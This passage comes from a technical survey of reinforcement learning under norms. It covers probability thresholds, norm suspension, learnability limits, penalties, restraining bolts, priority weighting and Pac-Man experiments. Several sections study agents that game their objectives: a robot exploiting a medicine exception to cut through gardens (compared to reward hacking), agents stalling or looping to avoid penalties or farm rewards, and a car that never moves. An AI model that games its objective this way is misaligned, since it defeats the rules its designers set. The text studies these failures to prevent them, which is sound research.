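The example uses the paper's special case of reaching a target, where the states that count as certain successes are the target states, so the result does not depend on how one reads the general procedure in the paper's appendix. The cause is that step 4 applies the threshold to the junction alone, although the requirement covers the whole trip and the first leg has already used all of the permitted risk. The budget-keeping shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues would block the fast route because the remaining budget at the junction would be zero.

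The test can also be too strict. If the robot reached another junction on only 5% of trips, a route from there that succeeded half the time would lower the overall probability by at most 0.025. With a threshold of 0.8, the algorithm would reject that route even if the policy's overall probability stayed well above 0.8.

To restore the guarantee, the algorithm can recompute the probability of success from the initial state before accepting a new action, and reject the change if the result is below $\lambda$. This requires solving one more system of linear equations per candidate. The rest of the proof then holds, since every accepted change improves the value and there are finitely many deterministic policies. The runs that Makarova and Abbas describe in detail ended with policies that met their thresholds, so their experiments did not reveal the problem.

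### Probability thresholds and randomisation

Restricting the agent to deterministic policies can lower the return, as in a CMDP. When the constraint is a threshold on a probability, how the agent randomises also matters.

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, study agents that maximise the probability of one outcome subject to a threshold on another. In one example, the agent can stay where it is or leave, and leaving is equally likely to take it to a target or a forbidden state. It has to avoid the forbidden state with probability at least 0.9, so it should leave in exactly 20% of runs. No stationary policy does this. If the agent leaves with any positive probability at each step, it is certain to leave eventually, and if it never leaves, it never reaches the target. It has to choose at random once, at the start,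 whether to leave or stay forever.

As the example of the robot waiting at B showed, a single lottery and a small chance of leaving at every step can have the same discounted cost. They can still differ in the probability of keeping the norm, so stationary policies are no longer enough when the norm sets a threshold on that probability.

Wagner and colleagues show that a lottery between two deterministic stationary policies always suffices for reaching one set of states while avoiding another. Tasks that recur forever can require more. Suppose a robot should keep visiting both its charger and its customers, and a single state offers one action towards each. A deterministic stationary policy visits only one of the two, and so does a lottery between such policies in any given run. Adding one bit to the state to record which the robot visited last lets it alternate, and a lottery between two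 deterministic policies then suffices again.

### Suspending norms that conflict

A threshold doesn't help in choosing a policy when no policy can meet it. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) starts from the case where an agent cannot keep all its norms. Every policy then has zero probability of keeping them all, so maximising that probability doesn't help the agent choose between policies. The paper instead lets the agent suspend a norm temporarily, with a penalty for doing so.

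Each norm consists of an LTL formula and a weight $w$. Because norms such as "always keep the rooms clean" have no end, the method uses Rabin automata, which accept or reject an infinite run according to which automaton states it visits infinitely often. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm at step $t$ incurs a penalty of $\gamma^t w$, and the norm's automaton stays in its current state as if the step had not happened. For example, the delivery robot at B could suspend the prohibition on gardens for one step and cross, but it would still have to notify the owner.

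The algorithm first looks for regions of the product MDP in which the agent can remain forever while satisfying every automaton. It then computes the lowest-penalty way to behave within those regions and to reach them. While acting, the agent reconsiders at each step which past suspensions best explain its history, so that an unlucky outcome doesn't commit it to a bad interpretation.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms, with a person who wanders between them. The robot had up to four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't interrupt people who are talking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and don't let people get hurt (40,000). The discount factor was 0.99.

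With only the cleaning norm, full compliance was impossible because the person kept making messes and the robot had to recharge. The robot suspended the norm while recharging, which avoided a flat battery and a permanent violation. When it encountered a puddle that would damage it but would dry in three steps, it waited. The penalty for waiting was $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 = 2.9701$, compared with 200 for vacuuming up the water.

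In another scenario there was broken glass on the floor. The person had a probability of 0.125 of entering the room at each step, so leaving the glass for a single step cost at least $1 + 0.125 \times 40{,}000 = 5{,}001$. The robot vacuumed it up and accepted the damage. In the last scenario the robot could also warn the person, who was on the phone and had a probability of 0.8 of still being on it when the robot arrived. Interrupting the call and then leaving the glass on the floor forever cost

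$$5 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 + \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 103.96,$$

which is less than 200, so the robot gave the warning and never cleaned up.

This last decision depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.995$, the total discounted penalty for leaving the glass forever would be about 204, and the robot would vacuum it up instead, even though the glass, the person and the importance of the norms were unchanged. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable, but they see drawbacks in finite horizons and long-run averages too.

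Unlike a method that sets a probability threshold, this one always returns a policy, but it does not guarantee any particular probability of compliance. The agent's behavior depends on the weights, which the designer has to choose well. The method also requires complete knowledge of the transition probabilities. Its running time is exponential in the number of norms because each norm multiplies both the states and the available choices. With ten norms, each ordinary action has 1,024 versions, one for each combination of norms to keep and suspend.

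### What an agent can learn from samples

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to learn to satisfy a formula from experience. The standard guarantee is PAC ("probably approximately correct"). For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the algorithm must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, return a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. The number of samples may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities.

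Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, consider algorithms guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy with high probability from a number of samples that can be bounded in advance. They prove that such an algorithm exists for a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula if and only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies the formula. "Stay out of gardens for the next 100 steps" meets this condition, but "never enter a garden" and "eventually deliver the parcel" do not.

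Their argument uses two nearly identical MDPs. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to a good state with probability $p$, the other leads to a bad state with probability $p$, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The good and bad states are permanent. The two MDPs differ only in which action is which. An agent that always takes the right action is certain to reach the good state eventually, and one that always takes the wrong action is certain to reach the bad one. Until the agent has seen a transition out of the starting state, it can only guess. After $N$ samples, it has seen none with probability at least $(1-p)^N$, which leads to the lower bound

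$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 2,300 samples if $p$ is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know $p$, no number of samples is enough for a guarantee. "Never reach the bad state" is just as hard to learn in these MDPs as "eventually reach the good state". Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on this problem with values of $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the number of samples required rose steeply as $p$ fell.

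For many norms, the designer can avoid the difficulty by fixing the length of a run. A robot that works shifts of 1,000 steps can learn to stay out of gardens for a shift. Discounting has a similar effect. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) note that discounted and finite-horizon rewards have PAC guarantees, and they extend these to any objective whose value a procedure can approximate step by step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, everything after the first 1,000 steps carries less than 0.005% of the total weight, so a finite part of the run nearly determines the result. A discounted count of violations in the product MDP is therefore learnable, but it gives late violations very little weight. The probability of never violating the norm weights early and late violations equally, but an agent cannot learn to maximise it with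 a PAC guarantee unless it knows more about its environment.

Wagner and colleagues supply the missing knowledge by assuming a known bound $B$ on the expected number of steps before the agent settles into its long-run behaviour. If the task is to reach one set of states subject to a threshold on reaching or avoiding another, about $B/\varepsilon^2$ samples per state-action pair then suffice, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better. With $B = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is on the order of a million samples per pair. The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the expected time to leave the starting state in the two MDPs above is $1/p$, so no single bound covers all values of $p$. For tasks that recur forever, the agent must also know a lower bound $p$ on certain transition probabilities, and the number of samples grows to about $1/p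 + B/\varepsilon^2$. In all these cases, the learned policy may miss the threshold by $\varepsilon$, so the designer may again have to train for a stricter one.

Without such knowledge, an agent can still converge to an optimal policy in the limit. These results usually concern reachability, the probability of ever reaching a set of target states, because satisfying any LTL formula reduces to reaching suitable regions of its product MDP. Ordinary discounted learning solves a different problem. If one route reaches the target with probability 0.9 in one step and another is certain to reach it in 20 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 gives the first a value of 0.89 and the second 0.82, although the second is more reliable.

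*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that runs in stages. In stage $k$, the algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least $1/2^k$, and it collects enough samples for an error of at most $1/2^k$ with a failure probability of at most $1/2^k$. If the smallest probability is one in a thousand, the assumption is correct from stage 10 onwards. At some later stage, the permitted error becomes smaller than the gap between the best deterministic policies and the next best, so any deterministic policy within that error is optimal. Because the failure probabilities have a finite sum, only finitely many stages fail. The algorithm therefore outputs only optimal policies from some stage onwards. But the agent cannot tell when it has reached that stage, because this depends on the smallest probability and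 the gap, which are unknown.

This algorithm estimates the whole MDP. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, achieve convergence with a form of Q-learning that stores only a value and a visit count for each state-action pair. For 1,000 states and 4 actions, this takes two tables of 4,000 entries, compared with up to 4 million estimated transition probabilities. Their method removes the discount factor and fixes the value of target states at 1 and of all other terminal states at 0. The usual convergence proof relies on discounting to shrink the errors, so it no longer applies. Chang and Bansal show that the errors still shrink when measured relative to the expected time until the run ends. On a standard set of benchmarks, a version that updates each episode backwards from its end found the optimal value every time, with far fewer samples than the best earlier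 method.

Their proof assumes that the agent cannot postpone the end of a run forever. This assumption fails if the robot is allowed to wait at B, since it could stay there forever. In principle, a designer can merge every region in which the agent could stay forever into a single state and apply the method to the result. But finding those regions requires knowing which transitions are possible, and an agent that learns only from samples may not have seen the rare ones yet.

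## Penalties for violations and priorities among norms

Instead of limiting violations or requiring a probability of compliance, a designer can subtract a fixed penalty $w$ from the reward each time the agent violates a norm. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(r_t - w\,c_t)\Big].$$

This is the same MDP that Lagrangian methods solve for a fixed multiplier, but those methods adjust the multiplier until the agent meets a limit. Here the designer sets the penalty once, and the method does not adjust it if it was badly chosen.

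In the basic robot example, the robot complies when $w$ exceeds 1, as it did with the Lagrange multiplier. In the blocked-road variant, complying can only mean taking the road, which has an expected discounted violation cost of 0.09. The robot takes the road when the value of doing so, $9 - 0.09w$, exceeds the value of cutting, $10 - w$, so $w$ must exceed $1/0.91$, or about 1.10.

### How large the penalty must be

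A designer who can't compute these values can still find a sufficient penalty under two conditions: every reward lies between 0 and some maximum $R_{\max}$, and every state offers an action that complies with the norm. Suppose the agent violates the norm in some state. Even if it earns $R_{\max}$ at every step from then on and never violates the norm again, its return from that state is at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma) - w$. If it chooses compliant actions from that state onwards, its return is at least 0. A violation is therefore never optimal if

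$$w > \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

For the delivery robot in the basic version, the bound is 100, although a penalty just above 1 is enough. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound rises to 1,000, while the penalty needed falls to 0.1. A tighter bound is the largest loss of return from complying, $V^*(s) - V_N^*(s)$, in any state. Any penalty above this is sufficient, but to compute this bound the designer has to solve the problem both with and without the norm.

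The bound fails if an early choice can lead to a later state with no compliant action, where a violation is unavoidable. Suppose one of two roads gives the robot a reward of 10 at the first step but leads, 50 steps later, to a closed stretch where the only way out is through a garden. The other road gives no reward and avoids all gardens. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first road is worth $10 - 0.9^{50}w$. Since $0.9^{50}$ is only about 0.005, the robot takes it unless $w$ exceeds about 1,940, far above the bound of 100. A longer delay would require an even higher penalty, so no formula based only on $R_{\max}$ and $\gamma$ can cover every case. For any particular finite MDP, some finite penalty is large enough, but its size depends on the details of the problem.

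Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, recommends not discounting violations when every run is certain to end, so that a distant but inevitable violation keeps its full weight. The agent then needs a separate value function for violations, because it still discounts rewards. Alcaraz also advises against penalties in general, arguing that an agent with unbounded rewards may always find one large enough to justify a violation. This holds for unbounded rewards, but a finite MDP has a largest reward, so the difficulty there is finding the right penalty. Alcaraz points out that multiplying the reward by 0 after a violation would not help either. It would benefit an agent about to receive a negative reward, and it would make two violations no worse than one.

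### Restraining bolts and the cost of paying for compliance

De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt in 2019, naming it after the device that makes droids obey in *Star Wars*. The bolt rewards the agent at each step where its run so far satisfies a given temporal-logic formula. Unlike penalising violations, rewarding compliance gives the agent a reason to prolong its run.

Suppose the bolt gives the delivery robot a reward of $r$ for each step as long as it has stayed out of gardens, and that the robot can also wait at the depot. Cutting through the garden is worth 10, because the robot violates the norm on its only step and so gets nothing from the bolt. The road takes two steps and is worth $9 + 1.9r$. Waiting forever is worth $10r$. To keep the robot out of the garden, $r$ must exceed about 0.53, but if it exceeds 1.11, the robot never leaves the depot.

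Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, give an example in which they find no suitable extra reward. The simulated merchant described earlier must not take wood from trees. With $\gamma = 0.9$, they calculate that the extra reward per step must exceed 103.14 to stop the merchant from taking the wood, but must be below 59.99 to stop the merchant from spending 15 steps in a dangerous area just to collect the extra reward.

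Their calculation deducts only one payment for taking the wood. But by the paper's own definition, "never take wood" stays false for the rest of the run, so the merchant should lose all later payments too. A payment of just over 22 would then deter it, and any payment from there up to 59.99 would produce the intended behaviour. The conflict returns if the merchant can stay in the dangerous area forever, because the upper limit then falls to about 21.6. Neufeld and colleagues also saw this problem in experiments, where agents got stuck in cycles that extended their runs.

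Their solution, the normative restraining bolt, penalises the agent whenever a violation specification becomes true. The idea comes from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who analysed an obligation as a statement that failing to fulfil it leads to a sanction. The delivery robot now gets no reward for waiting at the depot, so in the basic version any penalty above 1 makes it deliver by road.

Each norm has its own penalty. In one experiment, the merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to give up its goods when attacked there. In another, a penalty of 50 for not reaching the market by sunset made the merchant take a shorter, less profitable route. Neufeld and colleagues found these numbers by trial and error. That method becomes difficult when norms conflict, because raising the penalty for one violation can lead the agent to commit another.

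### One value function for each norm

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, published in 2025, Neufeld and colleagues treat each norm as a separate objective. The agent learns a value function $V_i$ for each norm $i$, equal to minus the expected discounted number of its violations, and another, $V_R$, for the reward. With the corresponding action values, it chooses the action that maximises

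$$Q_R(s,a) + \sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a).$$

For fixed weights, this is the penalty problem again. Keeping the values separate lets the designer define full compliance without first choosing weights. A policy is maximally compliant if it achieves the highest possible $V_i(s)$ for every norm $i$ and state $s$. The paper's first theorem is that such a policy minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm, which follows almost directly from the definition.

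Whether such a policy exists is a harder question. A sufficient condition is that every state has an action that is optimal for all the norms at once:

$$\bigcap_i \arg\max_{a}\, Q_i^*(s,a) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

An agent that always takes such an action follows an optimal policy for each norm separately, by the usual argument from the Bellman equation. The condition fails at B if the robot can leave through either a garden or a school playground, and one norm forbids the garden while another forbids the playground. Each exit is then the best choice under one norm and the worst under the other.

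Even where a maximally compliant policy exists, the theorem concerns only the discounted count of violations. In the earlier example of the key to a lawful route, a maximally compliant robot would choose ten violations starting at step 300 over one violation now.

Separate value functions also let the designer suspend a norm after training by setting its weight to 0. The stored values are still those of the old policy. Choosing actions by the new weighted sum does at least as well as that policy under the new weights, but may do worse than a retrained policy.

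### Finding weights that enforce an order

If norms conflict, the designer can rank them lexicographically. The agent keeps only the policies that are best for the top norm, then among these keeps only the ones that are best for the next norm, and so on. The reward only decides between policies that are equally good for every norm.

To enforce this order through penalties, Neufeld and colleagues use convex hull value iteration. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state. The convex hull version stores a set of vectors, each listing a policy's value for every norm and for the reward. In each sweep, the algorithm does the following for every state:

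1. It discounts the vectors of the possible next states and combines them according to the transition probabilities.
2. It adds the rewards and violations of the current step.
3. It pools the results for all actions and discards every vector that no choice of weights would make the best.

In the blocked-road variant, the depot ends up with two vectors, $(-0.09, 9)$ for "road" and $(-1, 10)$ for "cut". The designer's order selects "road", since it has the higher value for the norm. A linear program then finds the smallest weights under which the selected policy $\pi^*$ beats every other stored policy $\pi$ by a small margin $\varepsilon$:

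$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & \sum_i w_i\\
\text{subject to} \quad & V_R^{\pi^*}(s) + \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi^*}(s) \;\ge\; V_R^{\pi}(s) + \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi}(s) + \varepsilon.
\end{aligned}$$

For the robot, the constraint is $9 - 0.09w \ge 10 - w + \varepsilon$, which again gives a penalty of about 1.10.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on the merchant, whose top priority was to reach the market by sunset and whose second was to stay out of dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through a dangerous area. With only the norm against entering dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms and the computed weights, it crossed the unavoidable dangerous area to arrive on time but avoided another, even though the route through it had more resources.

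The computed weights were 15.5 for reaching the market and 57.5 for avoiding danger. Reaching the market was the more important norm, but it needed a smaller weight because the merchant already earns money by selling there, and a weight only has to add the incentive that the reward doesn't provide. For the norms about danger and giving up goods, the method computed minimum weights of 2.9 and 67.7, compared with the 5 and 120 that the team had chosen by hand in 2024.

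Finding the weights for the two conflicting norms in a small grid world took about two and a half hours on one processor core and used up to 256 GB of memory. The number of stored vectors can reach the number of deterministic policies, and each additional norm multiplies the number of states. The method is infeasible for problems with camera images.

### The car that never leaves the garage

Even with unlimited memory, a strict order can give absurd results. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) describe a self-driving car whose highest-priority norm is to avoid collisions. The car never leaves the garage, because every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying put carries none.

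The same thing happens to the delivery robot in the blocked-road variant if it can wait at the depot. Waiting has the vector $(0, 0)$, which is best for the norm, so the linear program selects a weight that makes waiting better than taking the road. That requires $9 - 0.09w$ to be negative, so the weight comes out just above 100, whereas any penalty between 1.10 and 100 would make the robot take the road. An excessive penalty is harmless when the agent can do its job without risking a violation, but here it stops the robot from delivering anything.

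Neufeld and colleagues therefore let the designer score whole policies instead of ranking norms strictly. Their score for a policy is

$$\zeta(\pi) = \frac{\text{average return}}{\text{highest possible return}} + \sum_i b^{k_i} f_i(\pi),$$

where $f_i$ is the average share of the possible violations of norm $i$ that the agent avoids, and $k_i$ is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. Two norms can share a rank. If $b$ is large enough, the score reproduces the lexicographic order. With a smaller $b$, a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight deterioration on a major one.

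An optimisation program proposes a set of penalties, the agent learns under them, and the program uses the score of the resulting policies to choose the next set. This method needs no model of the environment and works with neural networks, but it lacks the linear program's guarantee.

### Pac-Man under six sets of norms

Neufeld and colleagues tested the approach on a version of the arcade game Pac-Man, which researchers often use to test agents under norms. Pac-Man moves through a maze of 5 by 18 cells with 55 food pellets worth 10 points each. Eating all of them wins the game and earns 500 points. Two ghosts wander at random, and if Pac-Man collides with one, he loses 500 points and the game ends in defeat. After he eats either of the two power pellets, the ghosts are scared for a while and he can eat them for 200 points each. He loses 1 point with each step, and the highest possible score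 is 1,795.

The study used six sets of norms:

- **Vegan** forbids eating ghosts.
- **Vegetarian** adds a permission to eat the blue ghost, so only the orange one is off limits.
- **Hungry** requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reaches 100.
- **HungryVegan** combines the obligation to eat a ghost with the prohibition on eating any. The obligation has priority.
- **HungryVegetarian** also includes the permission, so Pac-Man can satisfy all the norms by eating the blue ghost.
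- **HungryPenaltyVegan** adds a contrary-to-duty obligation to HungryVegan: after eating a ghost, Pac-Man must give up a turn.

The agents learned with deep Q-networks (DQN) or PPO. Their input was 83 features of the game, such as the ghosts' positions, plus the current state of each norm's automaton. For each set of norms, the team first determined how many training steps the agents needed, up to 20 million. It then ran 100 trials with penalties between 50 and 5,000 and $b = 10$, training five policies per trial and testing each on 1,000 games. Finally, it trained 20 new policies with the selected penalties and tested each on 10,000 games, which matters because the best score among 100 trials is partly due to luck.

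| Norms | Algorithm | Hungry violations per game | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.647 | 3.712 | 84.2% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.727 | 3.644 | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93.1% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89.2% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 89.9% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 87.7% | 963 |
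| Hungry | DQN | 0.121 | – | 82.4% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 | – | 83.2% | 1,441 |
| HungryVegan | DQN | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18.1% | 44 |
| HungryVegan | PPO | 0.036 | 1.032 | 81.7% | 909 |
| HungryVegetarian | DQN | 0.173 | 0.206 | 89.4% | 1,223 |
| HungryVegetarian | PPO | 0.048 | 0.400 | 86.4% | 1,194 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | DQN | 0.119 | 0.860 | 77.4% | 856 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | PPO | 0.033 | 1.099 | 90.0% | 1,030 |

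In the rows without norms, the ghost column counts all ghosts eaten.

The Vegan norm almost eliminated ghost-eating. Agents without norms ate about 3.7 ghosts per game, close to the maximum of four, while agents under the norm ate fewer than one ghost per hundred games. The score fell from about 1,490 to between 840 and 870. With DQN, the uneaten ghosts would have been worth about 740 points, but the score fell by only 621, mostly because the agent won more games.

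The search selected a penalty of 1,637 for this norm, about eight times the value of a ghost. The exact figure matters little, because violations and scores barely changed once the penalty was high enough.

Under the Vegetarian norms, the DQN agents made full use of the permission to eat blue ghosts, eating 1.90 per game, slightly more than without norms. The PPO agents ate only 0.73 and scored about 250 points less. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that PPO had trouble using the provided features to tell the ghosts apart. Counting violations alone would make PPO look better here, because an agent that avoids every ghost also avoids the orange one.

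### What happened when the norms conflicted

In HungryVegan, Pac-Man does best by eating exactly one ghost early on and none afterwards. PPO came close. It missed the deadline in under 4% of games, ate 1.03 ghosts on average, and ate more than one in 5.6% of games.

DQN, by contrast, violated the higher-priority norm in about 41% of games, rarely ate a ghost, and won 18% of games. The averages imply that, in at least half of its games, Pac-Man neither ate a ghost nor violated the obligation to eat one. This is possible only if his score never reached 100, so the deadline never arrived. The robot that owes a notification and never makes another delivery avoids a violation in the same way. Penalising violations removes the reward for stalling, but an agent can still stall to avoid a penalty.

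DQN did much better with the contrary-to-duty norm added, missing the deadline in 12% of games and winning 77%. It always gave up a turn after eating a ghost, and PPO almost always did. These results don't show that the extra norm caused the improvement, since each set of norms had its own search for penalties.

The search was not always reliable. For HungryVegetarian, the study also reports an alternative set of penalties that was clearly better by the study's own measure $\zeta$. With these penalties, DQN reduced Hungry violations from 0.173 to 0.078 per game and forbidden ghosts from 0.206 to 0.052, while the average score fell by only about 40 points.

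With the same set of norms and $b = 10$, avoiding the Hungry violation in one more game out of a hundred counts as much as eating 0.2 fewer orange ghosts per game. Raising $b$ improved compliance with the Hungry norm slightly, but Pac-Man ate considerably more orange ghosts. This is a milder form of the parked-car problem, and it supports using a modest $b$.

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game and gave them the states of the automata. These agents ate 0.0009 ghosts per game under the Vegan norm. Under the Hungry norm they won 65% of games, compared with 86% for the best policy. Training failed for all three sets that combine the Hungry and Vegan norms. The agent receives a penalty immediately for eating a ghost but only later for not having eaten one, and it didn't learn to connect the later penalty with its cause.

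Searching for penalties avoids the enormous memory requirement but still takes a lot of computation. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so 100 trials with five policies each take about 2,500 core-hours. The authors expect the search to handle larger sets of norms with modestly more trials, but they have tested at most three norms at once.

### Comparison with earlier methods

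The study compares its results with published figures for Adam and Eiter's policy fix, which repairs a trained policy by planning ahead, and for OFTEN-DeepRL, which builds such repairs into the training of a neural network.

| Method | Vegan: violations per game | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations per game | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties with DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
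| Penalties with PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| OFTEN-DeepRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

For the Vegan norm, penalties led to fewer violations and higher scores with both DQN and PPO. For the Vegetarian norms, DQN scored higher than OFTEN-DeepRL but committed more violations, while PPO committed fewer violations but scored lower. The penalty method also used more training data, but it does not need a model of the game, whereas both other methods require the designer to write one as a logic program.

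### Norm-guided reinforcement learning

All these penalties depend on someone writing a violation specification for each norm. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) introduces norm-guided reinforcement learning, which instead uses the Normative Supervisor's theorem prover to decide what counts as a violation. The supervisor, described earlier as a filter for forbidden actions, lets the agent take any action during training but checks whether the norms provably forbid it. If they do, the agent receives a penalty in a second reward signal, which has its own value function.

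The advantage is that norms can use abstract concepts. In Neufeld's experiment, the only obligation was that Pac-Man be benevolent. Further rules stated that eating a person is not benevolent and that a blue ghost counts as a person. The prover derived the forbidden moves from these rules and the obligation.

The agent can combine its two value functions as a weighted sum or lexicographically. In the lexicographic version, it keeps only the actions with the best violation value and chooses the most rewarding of them. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty then makes no difference, because multiplying all violation values by the same positive number doesn't change their order. With a weighted sum, the size does matter, since halving the penalty has the same effect as halving its weight.

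The lexicographic version is a special case of a method in which the agent treats all actions whose violation value reaches a threshold as equally acceptable. Neufeld sets the threshold at 0, the strictest possible, which would keep the delivery robot waiting at the depot. With a threshold of −0.1, the road's violation value of −0.09 would be acceptable, and the robot would deliver the parcel. Some tolerance is also useful when the agent learns its values from samples, because noise will almost always make one of two equally compliant actions look slightly better.

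The experiment used a grid of only 5 by 3 cells with one ghost. The agents trained for 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games.

| Training | Supervisor also filters actions during the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Norm-guided | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Reward only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

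The weighted and lexicographic versions learned the same policy. With norm-guided training alone, Pac-Man still ate a ghost in one game out of seven. The filter alone stopped this but ruined his play, because he had learned a strategy that relied on eating ghosts. Combining the two gave the best score and almost no violations. Neufeld compares the filter alone to a car that detects that a road is private only when it gets there, and then has to turn back. A car trained with the norm would have chosen another route from the start.

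Norm-guided training handles contrary-to-duty obligations badly because every forbidden action incurs the same penalty. Suppose a robot is forbidden to cross a garden but, if it has to cross, should keep to the edge. Walking along the edge and walking through the flower beds are both forbidden, so the robot receives the same penalty for either and takes the faster route. Normative restraining bolts avoid this by penalizing violations of each norm separately.

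Conflicts cause a related problem. When one norm overrides another, the prover treats the overridden norm as if it didn't apply, so the agent receives no penalty for violating it. Neufeld considers this reasonable if the conflict was outside the agent's control, but notes that a penalty may be appropriate if the agent's own actions caused it.

### Exceptions that the agent brings about

The thesis by Alcaraz examines who caused a norm to stop applying. Its pipeline, π-NoCCHIO, keeps the two value functions and the lexicographic choice of norm-guided reinforcement learning but replaces the theorem prover with a judge based on argumentation. Each stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police, has a model that supplies arguments for and against applying a norm in the current situation.

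In one example, the norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis may stop to pick up passengers, but accepts that this exception doesn't cover a taxi that is out of service. The police argue that the exception doesn't apply on a high-speed road or when there is a parking space nearby. The judge accepts an argument if nobody attacks it or if other accepted arguments defeat all its attackers. If the norm still applies after this process and the agent has not complied with it, the judge records a violation.

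Norm-guided reinforcement learning evaluates the chosen action against one consistent set of norms, while Alcaraz's judge evaluates the state the agent has reached and allows stakeholders to disagree. The designer can disconnect the stakeholder models after training, which keeps their contents private, and reconnect them to investigate an accident. Neither method guarantees full compliance, because the agent must still act in states where every action leads to a violation.

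Any system with exceptions gives the agent a way to avoid a norm without violating it. If a delivery robot may cross the garden only when carrying urgent medicine, it could pick up a packet nobody ordered and cut through on every trip. No penalty for violations, however large, would deter the robot, because it commits none. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward function.

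The judge can distinguish this robot from one that a pharmacy has sent only if the state records how the medicine got on board. The thesis tests remedies in settings that differ in whether the agent or an outside source defeats the norm, and in whether a fully compliant path to the goal exists. Some settings also include a second goal that the agent can reach only by passing through a state that defeats the norm. These settings matter because penalising every exception that an agent brings about would also punish a robot that collects medicine for a patient and happens to pass a garden on the way.

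## Whether one reward function can replace the constraints

A penalty makes a norm part of the reward. In the basic version of the robot example, any penalty above 1 keeps the robot out of the garden. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. This implies that a reward function can always replace limits, budgets and thresholds. Szepesvári notes in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that constrained problems go directly against a literal reading of the hypothesis.

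### What counts as a replacement

Whether a single reward can replace a constraint depends on what the replacement has to achieve. The designer could ask for a reward function that:

- has a given policy among its optimal policies;
- has only acceptable policies as its optimal policies;
- ranks all policies, good and bad, in the same order as the constrained problem.

In the basic version with a limit of 0.2, the best policy cuts through the garden with probability $p = 0.2$. Under any fixed reward, the value at the depot is an average of two action values, so it is highest at $p = 0$, highest at $p = 1$, or the same for every $p$.

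A reward of 0 for everything makes $p = 0.2$ one of the optimal policies, since every policy is then optimal. If the policy is deterministic, the designer can make it the only optimal one by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent follows it and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate therefore call this version of the question rather trivial in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023).

No fixed reward has $p = 0.2$ as its only optimum, and none can reproduce the constrained problem's ranking of policies. That problem ranks policies higher as $p$ rises to 0.2 and ranks every policy with a larger $p$ below the feasible ones. The value under a fixed reward changes at a constant rate as $p$ increases, so it cannot rise until 0.2 and then drop.

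Skalse and Abate mostly use the ranking standard. Learning rarely finds the exact optimum in a complex environment, so they want the reward to order imperfect policies correctly too. This is a good reason to care about the ranking, but the standard is strict. A penalty with exactly the right optimal policies still fails the standard if it misranks a policy that nobody would use. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) adds that a preference relation alone does not determine a reward function. One must first decide how a reward should express the preference, for example through the value of a policy at the starting state.

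### Conditions under which one reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither accept nor reject the hypothesis but work out what it requires. They start from preferences between lotteries over runs. A lottery gives each possible run a probability, so every policy produces one. A single reward that depends only on the current step can represent the preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

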